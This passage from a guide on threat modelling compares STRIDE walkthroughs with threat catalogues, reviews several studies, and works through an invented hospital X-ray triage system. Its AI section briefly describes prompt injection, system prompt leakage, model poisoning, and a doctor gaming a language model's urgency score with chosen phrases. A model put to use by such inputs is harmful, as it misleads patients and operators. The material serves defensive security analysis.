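The trial also compared two kinds of catalogue. Half of the professionals given a catalogue used one written for air traffic, with 32 threats in 155 pages, and the other half used a general one, with 621 threats in about 2,500 pages. Eighteen master's students did the same exercise in pairs, each pair using one of the two catalogues. The students considered the air-traffic catalogue more useful, but the quality of their results didn't differ significantly between the two catalogues. Every pair had a catalogue, so the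 experiment doesn't show whether novices do better with one than without.

The general catalogue's size caused trouble for some of the professionals. One who had no catalogue watched neighbours using it and said they got lost in its pages and kept coming back to the same few items. Others complained that it didn't link threats directly to safeguards. People with the air-traffic catalogue found it easier to browse, although some security experts thought the entries in both catalogues were too generic.

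Before the experiments, 20 air-traffic experts with an average of 17.5 years of experience took part in group interviews. The more senior experts preferred to come up with threats themselves and then check the catalogue for any they had missed. They also valued the shared vocabulary, since analysts from different organisations often misunderstand each other. This supports walking through the system before consulting the catalogue, at least for experienced people. Novices come up with fewer threats on their own, so they depend more on how easily they can search the catalogue.

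The specialists rated the quality of the threats, meaning whether they were significant and specific to the control tower. The researchers chose not to count threats because a participant could copy any number of entries from a catalogue, relevant or not. That was sensible, but it means the study does not show what share of the threats each group missed.

Labunets's doctoral thesis, *Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2016), which includes experiments with novices and professionals, likewise lists catalogues among the factors that can affect how effective an assessment is. Scandariato and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Meland and others, in which seven professionals used two libraries of reusable threat models, one of complete diagrams and the other of fragments arranged by STRIDE category. The professionals found about the same number and type of threats with each.

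Dhillon, a practitioner, reported on a method close to a combined one. His company's analysts added details such as programming languages and protocols to their data-flow diagrams, then compared the diagrams with a library of 35 patterns that often lead to weaknesses. He cited 30 industrial projects and wrote that this found threats as well as STRIDE did and took less time. Scandariato and colleagues point out that he supported this only with anecdotes.

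### Three methods on a system with language models

All of this concerns ordinary software and operations. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tested methods designed for AI on a working system at a small company. The system uses large language models to read customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and to write market reports for them. Its data-flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

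Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the literature in June 2025, reduced 337 papers to eight, and chose three methods that start from a diagram. The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets such as data and models. ADMIn lists attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI matches a diagram to catalogue entries. The researchers applied all three methods themselves, concentrating on four processes that use AI and the flows in and out of them. They compared the results with OWASP's ten risk categories for language-model applications, one of which didn't apply.

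| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
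| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covered, out of nine | 3 | 4 | 4 |

All three methods together would have covered the same four categories as ADMIn alone. The five categories that all three missed are mostly about what surrounds the model. Improper output handling means passing a model's output to another program without checking it, and excessive agency means giving a model more power to act than it should have. System prompt leakage reveals the model's hidden instructions. Misinformation is harmful when people rely on false output, such as an invented figure in a market report.

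The missing supply-chain threats are the most surprising, because the company buys its language models from an outside provider and ThreatFinderAI searches catalogues that include attacks on suppliers. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues explain that none of the methods gives analysts explicit supply-chain elements, such as third-party libraries, to draw or look up. The focus on four processes and their flows may also have contributed, since a compromised model can arrive from outside that part of the diagram. In the triage system, a team that examined only inference and its adjacent flows would see the current weights arriving from the registry (flow 11) but not the download from the hub (flow 9).

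Some of the scores depend on how strictly the researchers matched threats to categories. The AI-as-a-Service framework includes evasion, which is close to prompt injection, where an attacker writes input that overrides the model's instructions. The researchers left a category empty when the match wasn't clear. A more generous reader might have given the framework four out of nine instead of three, so the difference between those scores means little.

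Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven questions, including how well it revealed AI-specific threats and how little effort it would take to use regularly. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology. The developers had not used any of the methods, but had read a report that described each one, listed the threats it had found and showed its coverage of the OWASP categories. Their ratings are therefore first impressions from a report in which ThreatFinderAI already looked good.

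Their comments give some idea of what a catalogue of AI threats can offer a team without security specialists. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't have caught data leaking through cloud services on its own. To adopt a method, they wanted templates or checklists, a short training session, and a link to their existing task-tracking software.

### When the reference list is a catalogue

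Researchers marked both the three AI methods and the students' STRIDE analyses against a catalogue. This makes marking quick and repeatable and lets other researchers check the result, but it also means that only threats already in the catalogue can count.

Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if it clearly related to a leaf of a published threat tree. A student who found a threat specific to the newspaper system that no leaf covered would have lost precision and gained no recall. Similarly, in the comparison by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, a method would have gained nothing by finding a threat outside OWASP's ten categories, which are incomplete by design.

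Measuring completeness against a catalogue can't show whether looking threats up works better than going through the system part by part, because a team that considered each of the nine applicable categories in OWASP's list would score nine out of nine by definition. All three methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested combine a diagram with a built-in list of threats, so the study didn't test such a lookup or plain STRIDE. The result shows that these methods leave gaps relative to OWASP's list, but not that a team with the list would understand the company's system better.

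The triage system illustrates how much measured completeness depends on the reference list. The table below compares the threats found by the earlier walk and lookup with three lists. The third list contains the twelve threats that can cause a hazard, including one that neither method found, the misuse of metal markers to get some patients' X-rays read sooner (T16).

| Reference list | Found by the walk | Found by the lookup |
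|---|---|---|
| Nine threats from the lookup | 6 (67%) | 9 (100%) |
| Twelve threats from the walk | 12 (100%) | 6 (50%) |
| Twelve threats that can cause a hazard | 10 (83%) | 6 (50%) |

The ranking of the two analyses depends on which list they are scored against, and each gets a perfect score against its own list. The numbers are invented, but the effect would appear in any system where the two lists differ.

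Experts can instead write a reference list for the particular system, so that it can include threats that depend on how the system's parts are connected. To evaluate ThreatFinderAI, von der Assen and colleagues had security and data science experts develop a threat model for a healthcare platform that collects and shares clinical data and trains models on it. Different types of users then tried to recreate the model with the tool, and the experts assessed their attempts. The researchers concluded that users found the tool easy to work with and that it effectively supports finding threats. They also acknowledged that they couldn't prove the experts' model exhaustive or correct, since no perfect threat model exists to test against. Agreement with experts is still useful evidence for a hospital that can't afford to hire them. But users get no credit for identifying a threat the experts don't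 know about, such as hospital staff misusing markers.

The 2025 experiment with fabricated threats suggested that a diagram alone may not be much help to someone checking a finished list of threats. In their summary of that work, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues add that written descriptions of the system and the threats are sometimes more useful than the diagram for judging how much an analysis has covered. This is a reason for a team to send the description along with the diagram when it asks a colleague to review its list.

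### The comparison that these studies leave out

None of these experiments compared the threats one group found using a diagram and STRIDE's questions with those another group found in the same ML system using a catalogue. The air-traffic trial is the closest to a test of catalogues, because some of the professionals worked without one, but it concerned a control tower and measured quality rather than recall. The study at the small company concerned AI but compared only mixtures of approaches.

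There is also little evidence about what people who build ML systems do in practice. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues write that little is known about whether practitioners accept the methods designed for AI, or how much effort it takes to fit them into existing work. A survey of 51 well-known companies, cited by Scandariato and colleagues, found that 35 carried out risk-driven reviews of their designs, but it covered software in general and didn't report whether the companies used STRIDE. The best description in these studies of how experienced people combine their own thinking with a catalogue is of the senior air-traffic analysts, who think first and consult the catalogue afterwards.

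A fair comparison would need several teams for each method. In the first two years of the newspaper study, ten teams with the same training, trees and system had recall ranging from 0.13 to 0.96, so a trial with one team per method would mostly measure which team was better. The comparison would also need a reference list that neither method had produced on its own, for instance one that pooled every team's correct threats and added those from people who know the hazards, such as radiologists and technicians.

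## Checking a threat list and choosing where to spend effort

Until somebody runs that comparison, a hospital has to judge its own list without it. The person who accepts or rejects the list, perhaps the head of patient safety, probably wasn't there when the team wrote it and may know little about security. They can still catch many of its faults, because skipping part of the analysis usually leaves a gap in the paperwork.

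### Three checks on paper

The reviewer needs the diagram, the table of cells from the walk, the marked copy of the catalogue, and the hazard list with its causes.

| What the reviewer checks | What a failure looks like on paper |
|---|---|
| Each cell of the diagram has a threat or a reason for having none | Blank cells, "n/a" all the way down a column, or fewer entries than the diagram calls for |
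| Each catalogue entry has a decision with a reason | No edition or date, "not applicable" with nothing beside it, or threats in the catalogue's own words |
| Somebody has looked for deliberate causes of each hazard | A hazard whose only causes are faults and mistakes, or no record of who took part |

The reviewer first counts the cells. The invented triage diagram needs 72 entries, so a list with 66 may have left out a process, which has six entries. Then the reviewer reads the reasons. "Internal flow, trusted" is a poor reason for dismissing flow 3 because nobody can test it. "Both programs run on one machine that only two vendor staff can log in to" is better because the vendor can confirm or deny it.

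The triage lookup used 30 catalogue entries, so there should be 30 decisions. The reviewer should be suspicious if none of them is "unknown". A hospital can't see inside the vendor's cloud, so if every answer is confident, either the vendor helped or somebody guessed, and the record should show which.

On the finished hazard list, H1 (an urgent X-ray read too late) has nine deliberate causes and H3 (a missing or stale worklist) has three. H2 (a result attached to the wrong patient) has only one, the refiled image (T7). There may be no others, but the reviewer should ask who looked for them and whether anyone who handles X-rays took part. The team found the misuse of metal markers (T16) only by working backwards from the hazard.

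A blank is a reason to send the list back, but an open question can stay if it has a name and a date beside it and the team treats the threat as real until the question is answered. For example, the team doesn't yet know whether a specially made image could slow down scoring, so for now it should list that as a possible cause of H3.

A list can pass these checks and still be wrong, because the checks show only that somebody considered each item. To test the list's quality, the reviewer can pick ten dismissed cells that lie on a path to a hazard and ask someone who wasn't at the sessions to argue that each one contains a threat. At ten minutes a cell, this takes less than two hours. If any of the ten contains a real threat, the team should recheck every cell it dismissed for the same reason.

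### The assumptions behind the missing threats

Analysts often dismiss a threat because of an assumption about the system. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) classifies 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of one online service that creates and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Master's students wrote 91 of the models and experts wrote five, in sessions of two and a half hours.

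About 59% of the assumptions were used to exclude threats. Others explained why a threat existed or how much priority it deserved. The writers stated the effect on the threats in only 30% of cases. One wrote "passwords are encrypted" without saying which threats this removed. Another wrote that repudiation by the print service posed no threat, but gave no reason. Experts used assumptions to exclude threats more often than students did (74% against 58%), although the experts' share comes from only 38 assumptions.

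Counting only clear cases, the researchers judged 39 of the students' 602 assumptions (6.5%) and one of the experts' assumptions to be implausible. A quarter of the students had at least one implausible assumption in their model. One student, for example, assumed that delivery status reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, although they show who has received and read a document.

Van Landuyt and Joosen didn't measure how many real threats people missed because of the wrong assumptions. They studied only one system and left out denial of service and elevation of privilege. They acknowledge that the time limit may have encouraged people to rule threats out, but argue that industrial teams are short of time too, which seems fair.

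Their main advice is to record both the condition and its effect, so that if the condition turns out to be false, the team can find every threat it dismissed on that basis. An assumption that explains why a threat exists should be recorded next to that threat. They also mention a template by Shostack with fields for the impact if the assumption is wrong, whom to ask about it, and who is following it up.

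For the triage system, an audit might start with these assumptions, which are again an illustration.

| Assumption | Threats it would exclude | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Only archive staff can change a stored image | T7, T13 | Ask who has accounts and who shares a password |
| The hub's copy of the weights is clean | T3 | Ask the vendor why it trusts whoever uploaded them |
| Each report comes from the radiologist named on it | T10 | Find out whether a password alone is enough to log in |
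| Radiologists read X-rays so quickly that the order doesn't matter | All nine causes of H1 | Measure the longest wait on a busy Monday |

The reviewer should start with the last row, because if it is false, nine causes that had been ruled out must be considered again. It is also the easiest row to check.

Assumptions about people are harder to spot. In the study, 17% of the assumptions concerned attackers or trust in outside parties, but only 7% did so explicitly. These assumptions can become false without any change to the system, for example when attackers learn a new technique or a trusted supplier gets a new owner. The reviewer should therefore ask the team directly whom it trusts and what it assumes attackers can't do or wouldn't want to do.

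### Lists that a tool generated

Threat-modelling tools can fill every cell of a threat list without anyone having thought about the entries, because they apply rules from a built-in library to the elements of a diagram. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka (2024), in *I’m Getting Information that I Can Act on Now*, showed 15 practitioners, mostly software engineers and security experts, two reports from such tools on a system for immunisation records. One came from Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool and the other from OWASP's Threat Dragon.

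The Threat Dragon report listed 133 threats, but 102 of them were placeholders such as "A generic tampering threat", with an equally uninformative line for the safeguard. Six participants scrolled through so many of these that they missed the more detailed threats further down. The Microsoft report described threats more clearly, naming particular technologies and showing the two components involved. However, it suggested no safeguard for some threats, and participants thought readers might assume those threats didn't need one.

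Every threat was rated "high" in the Microsoft report and "medium" in the Threat Dragon report, so a hospital can't use these ratings to decide which threats to trace to hazards first.

Jawad and colleagues asked whether people could act on the reports, not how many real threats the reports missed, and newer versions of the tools may do better. But some gaps follow from how the rules work. A rule can respond only to what the drawing contains. It can mark flow 6 for tampering, as it would any other flow, but the arrow doesn't show that radiologists' reports become next month's labels. The drawing also has no symbol for ward staff misusing a metal marker (T16), so no rule can flag it. The two tools check only one component, or one exchange between two components, at a time, whereas the false reports in T10 have to pass through six flows to delay an urgent X-ray.

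Lists built for AI have gaps as well, such as the missing supplier threats in the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues.

A reviewer who receives a generated list should delete the placeholders before doing the three checks. Any cell this leaves empty needs either a threat or a reason why none applies.

### Estimating what both methods missed

A threat that neither method found leaves no blank cell. Biologists have a similar problem when counting the animals in a forest, and they estimate the total by capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark them and let them go, then later catch a second batch and see what share is marked. If two thirds of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about two thirds of the population.

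In the triage example, the walk is the first catch and the lookup is the second. The lookup found nine threats, and the walk had already found six of them, or two thirds. If the walk found two thirds of all the threats there are, its twelve threats imply a total of 18. In general, if one method finds *n*₁ threats, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists, then

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

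This gives an estimated total of 12 × 9 / 6 = 18 threats. Only 15 were found, so about three are missing. Among the threats that can cause a hazard, the walk found ten and the lookup found six, with five in common. The estimated total for these is 10 × 6 / 5 = 12, and 11 were found.

This formula can be biased when the numbers are small. A correction by Chapman adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

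estimated total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

The results are then about 17.6 and 11.8. Chapman's version also works when the lists have nothing in common, where the simple formula would divide by zero. If the lists of 12 and 9 threats had no overlap, it would give 129, but the team more likely described the same threats in different words than missed more than a hundred.

Software engineers borrowed the idea in the 1970s, when Mills, at IBM, planted artificial faults in a program and counted how many the testers found. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its use in software inspections to 1992. Inspectors search a document for faults separately, then use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many faults remain. A threat analysis that uses two methods can be treated the same way, with each method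 as an inspector.

That is unfortunately where the method is weakest. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several formulas on inspections of eight requirements documents by software professionals at NASA. The researchers knew roughly how many faults each document contained, and the estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas was accurate enough. With four or more, the best kind had a typical error of 5% to 16%.

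Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the estimates were too low, because software doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, one of which is that every fault is equally easy to find.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated two inspectors checking a document with 30 faults, running 1,000 inspections in each of 48 settings. They concluded that Chapman's formula was the best of the six they tried for estimating the total number of faults. Its typical estimate was exactly right when both inspectors were good and every fault was easy to spot, but 53% too low when the same inspectors checked a document where 20 of the 30 faults were hard to spot. The typical estimate wasn't too high in any of the 48 settings.

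Those simulated inspectors worked independently, but a walk and a lookup may not. The odds ratio, α, measures the connection:

α = (found by both × found by neither) / (found only by the walk × found only by the lookup)

For the triage system, rearranging the formula gives the number of threats found by neither method as α × 6 × 3 / 6, or 3α. The estimate of 18 assumes that the methods are independent, so α is 1 and three threats are missing. If the same analysts made both lists, or took them from the same sources, they would tend to find and miss the same threats, and the estimate would be too low. With α at 3, for example, nine threats would be missing. If the methods cover different kinds of threat, the lists will overlap less for that reason alone, and the estimate would be too high. With α at ⅓, only one threat would be missing.

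Both effects are probably at work in the triage example. Anyone would think of a flooded server, and obvious threats like that push the estimate down. But the catalogues focus on attacks on models, while the walk focuses on how the hospital connected its parts, and this difference pushes the estimate up. The team can't tell which effect is stronger, because calculating α requires the number of missing threats, which is what the team is trying to estimate.

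The estimate also depends on which threats are counted as matches. If a stricter reviewer accepted only four of the six matches, the estimated total would rise from 18 to 27. Neither method is suited to finding T16, so the overlap gives no evidence of it. The estimate of 12 hazard-causing threats equals the number on the list after the team added T16, but this is a coincidence of the invented numbers.

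The estimate is therefore only a prompt to look further, not a measurement. If it is well above the number of threats found, the team should go back to the diagram or ask someone new. An estimate close to the number found is no reason to stop, because the estimates in the inspection studies that were wrong were mostly too low. The team has to do the count before the people who made each list see the other one, and leave out any threats it adds afterwards.

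### Which method to lead with

A team should do both the STRIDE walkthrough and the catalogue lookup if it has time. If it doesn't, it can use the table to help decide where to put most of its effort.

| Situation | Lead with | Why | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security experts | The catalogue, read by people who know the work | It supplies attacks they wouldn't think of | Evidence from one small trial |
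| Bought-in model, reached only through an interface | A walk of everything around the model | The team can see its own inputs and what it does with the outputs | Mostly reasoning |
| Unusual architecture | A walk, with extra symbols for the unusual parts | Catalogue writers had other systems in mind | Mostly reasoning |
| Late review | Each hazard, worked backwards | The team needs to know first which threats should stop the launch | Reasoning |
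| Little time | A walk limited to the assets on which patients' safety depends | Professionals found more of the important threats this way | Evidence from two industrial cases |

The evidence in the first row is the small air-traffic trial, which is also a reason for security experts not to skip the catalogue.

The study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues gives some support for a plain walk when the model is bought in, because the gaps it found were mostly in what surrounds the model. The researchers also thought that ADMIn's attacks on models had limited relevance for a company that doesn't build its own, and suggested that this may be why the company's developers rated ADMIn lower for finding relevant threats. But nobody tried a plain walk on that system, so its advantage there is only inferred.

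The experiment with the shoulder robot supports drawing the unusual parts of a system, but it didn't compare a walk with a catalogue.

In a late review, any serious finding may delay the launch. Starting from the hazards reveals the findings that would justify a delay, and the team can follow the system as built instead of an old design document.

The evidence for the last row comes from work on eSTRIDE in the car industry. A triage team that uses this shortcut should trace patient safety back through the training data before deciding what to leave out.

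Several rows can apply at once. The hospital in the example uses a model it bought and may have no security experts. It could spend an afternoon on the catalogue, mainly to learn what evasion and poisoning are, and then work through the part of the system it can see. The diagram of that part has 11 elements and 33 cells, which would take five and a half hours at ten minutes per cell.

### When to walk the system again

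Van Landuyt and Joosen found that 65% of the assumptions in their study referred directly to elements of the diagram. When one of those elements changes, the team has to reread the assumptions about it and reopen the threats they excluded. For the triage system, these changes would call for a new walk of the affected part:

- The system gains a component or a flow, such as a second clinic that sends in X-rays.
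- More people can reach something, as when the vendor sells the service to other hospitals.
- The images, labels or starting weights come from a new source.
- Someone uses the score for a new purpose, such as letting low-scored X-rays wait until the next day.
- The safety engineers add a hazard.

To decide how much to recheck, the team can follow the dependencies that *Threat Modeling for AI* traces between assets, from the training data through the model to its outputs. A new source of labels means rechecking everything from flow 6 onwards, while a new password rule for the archive means rechecking only the archive and its flows. Monthly retraining from the same sources doesn't require a new walk, and neither does a new edition of a catalogue.

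Some changes require both walking the diagram again and checking the catalogue again. Suppose the vendor adds a language model that reads the ward doctor's written request and adjusts the urgency score. The diagram gains an external entity, a process and two flows, which add 14 cells to the existing 72. The catalogue entries on prompt injection had been marked "not applicable" because the classifier took only images, and that reason no longer holds. The hazard list also needs review, because a doctor who learns which phrases raise the score can move a patient up the queue, as the ward staff did with the metal markers.

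The hospital would probably notice that change, but it might not hear that the vendor had switched to different starting weights. It can ask for a contract clause requiring the vendor to give notice of new sources of weights or training data, and of new customers who can query the model.
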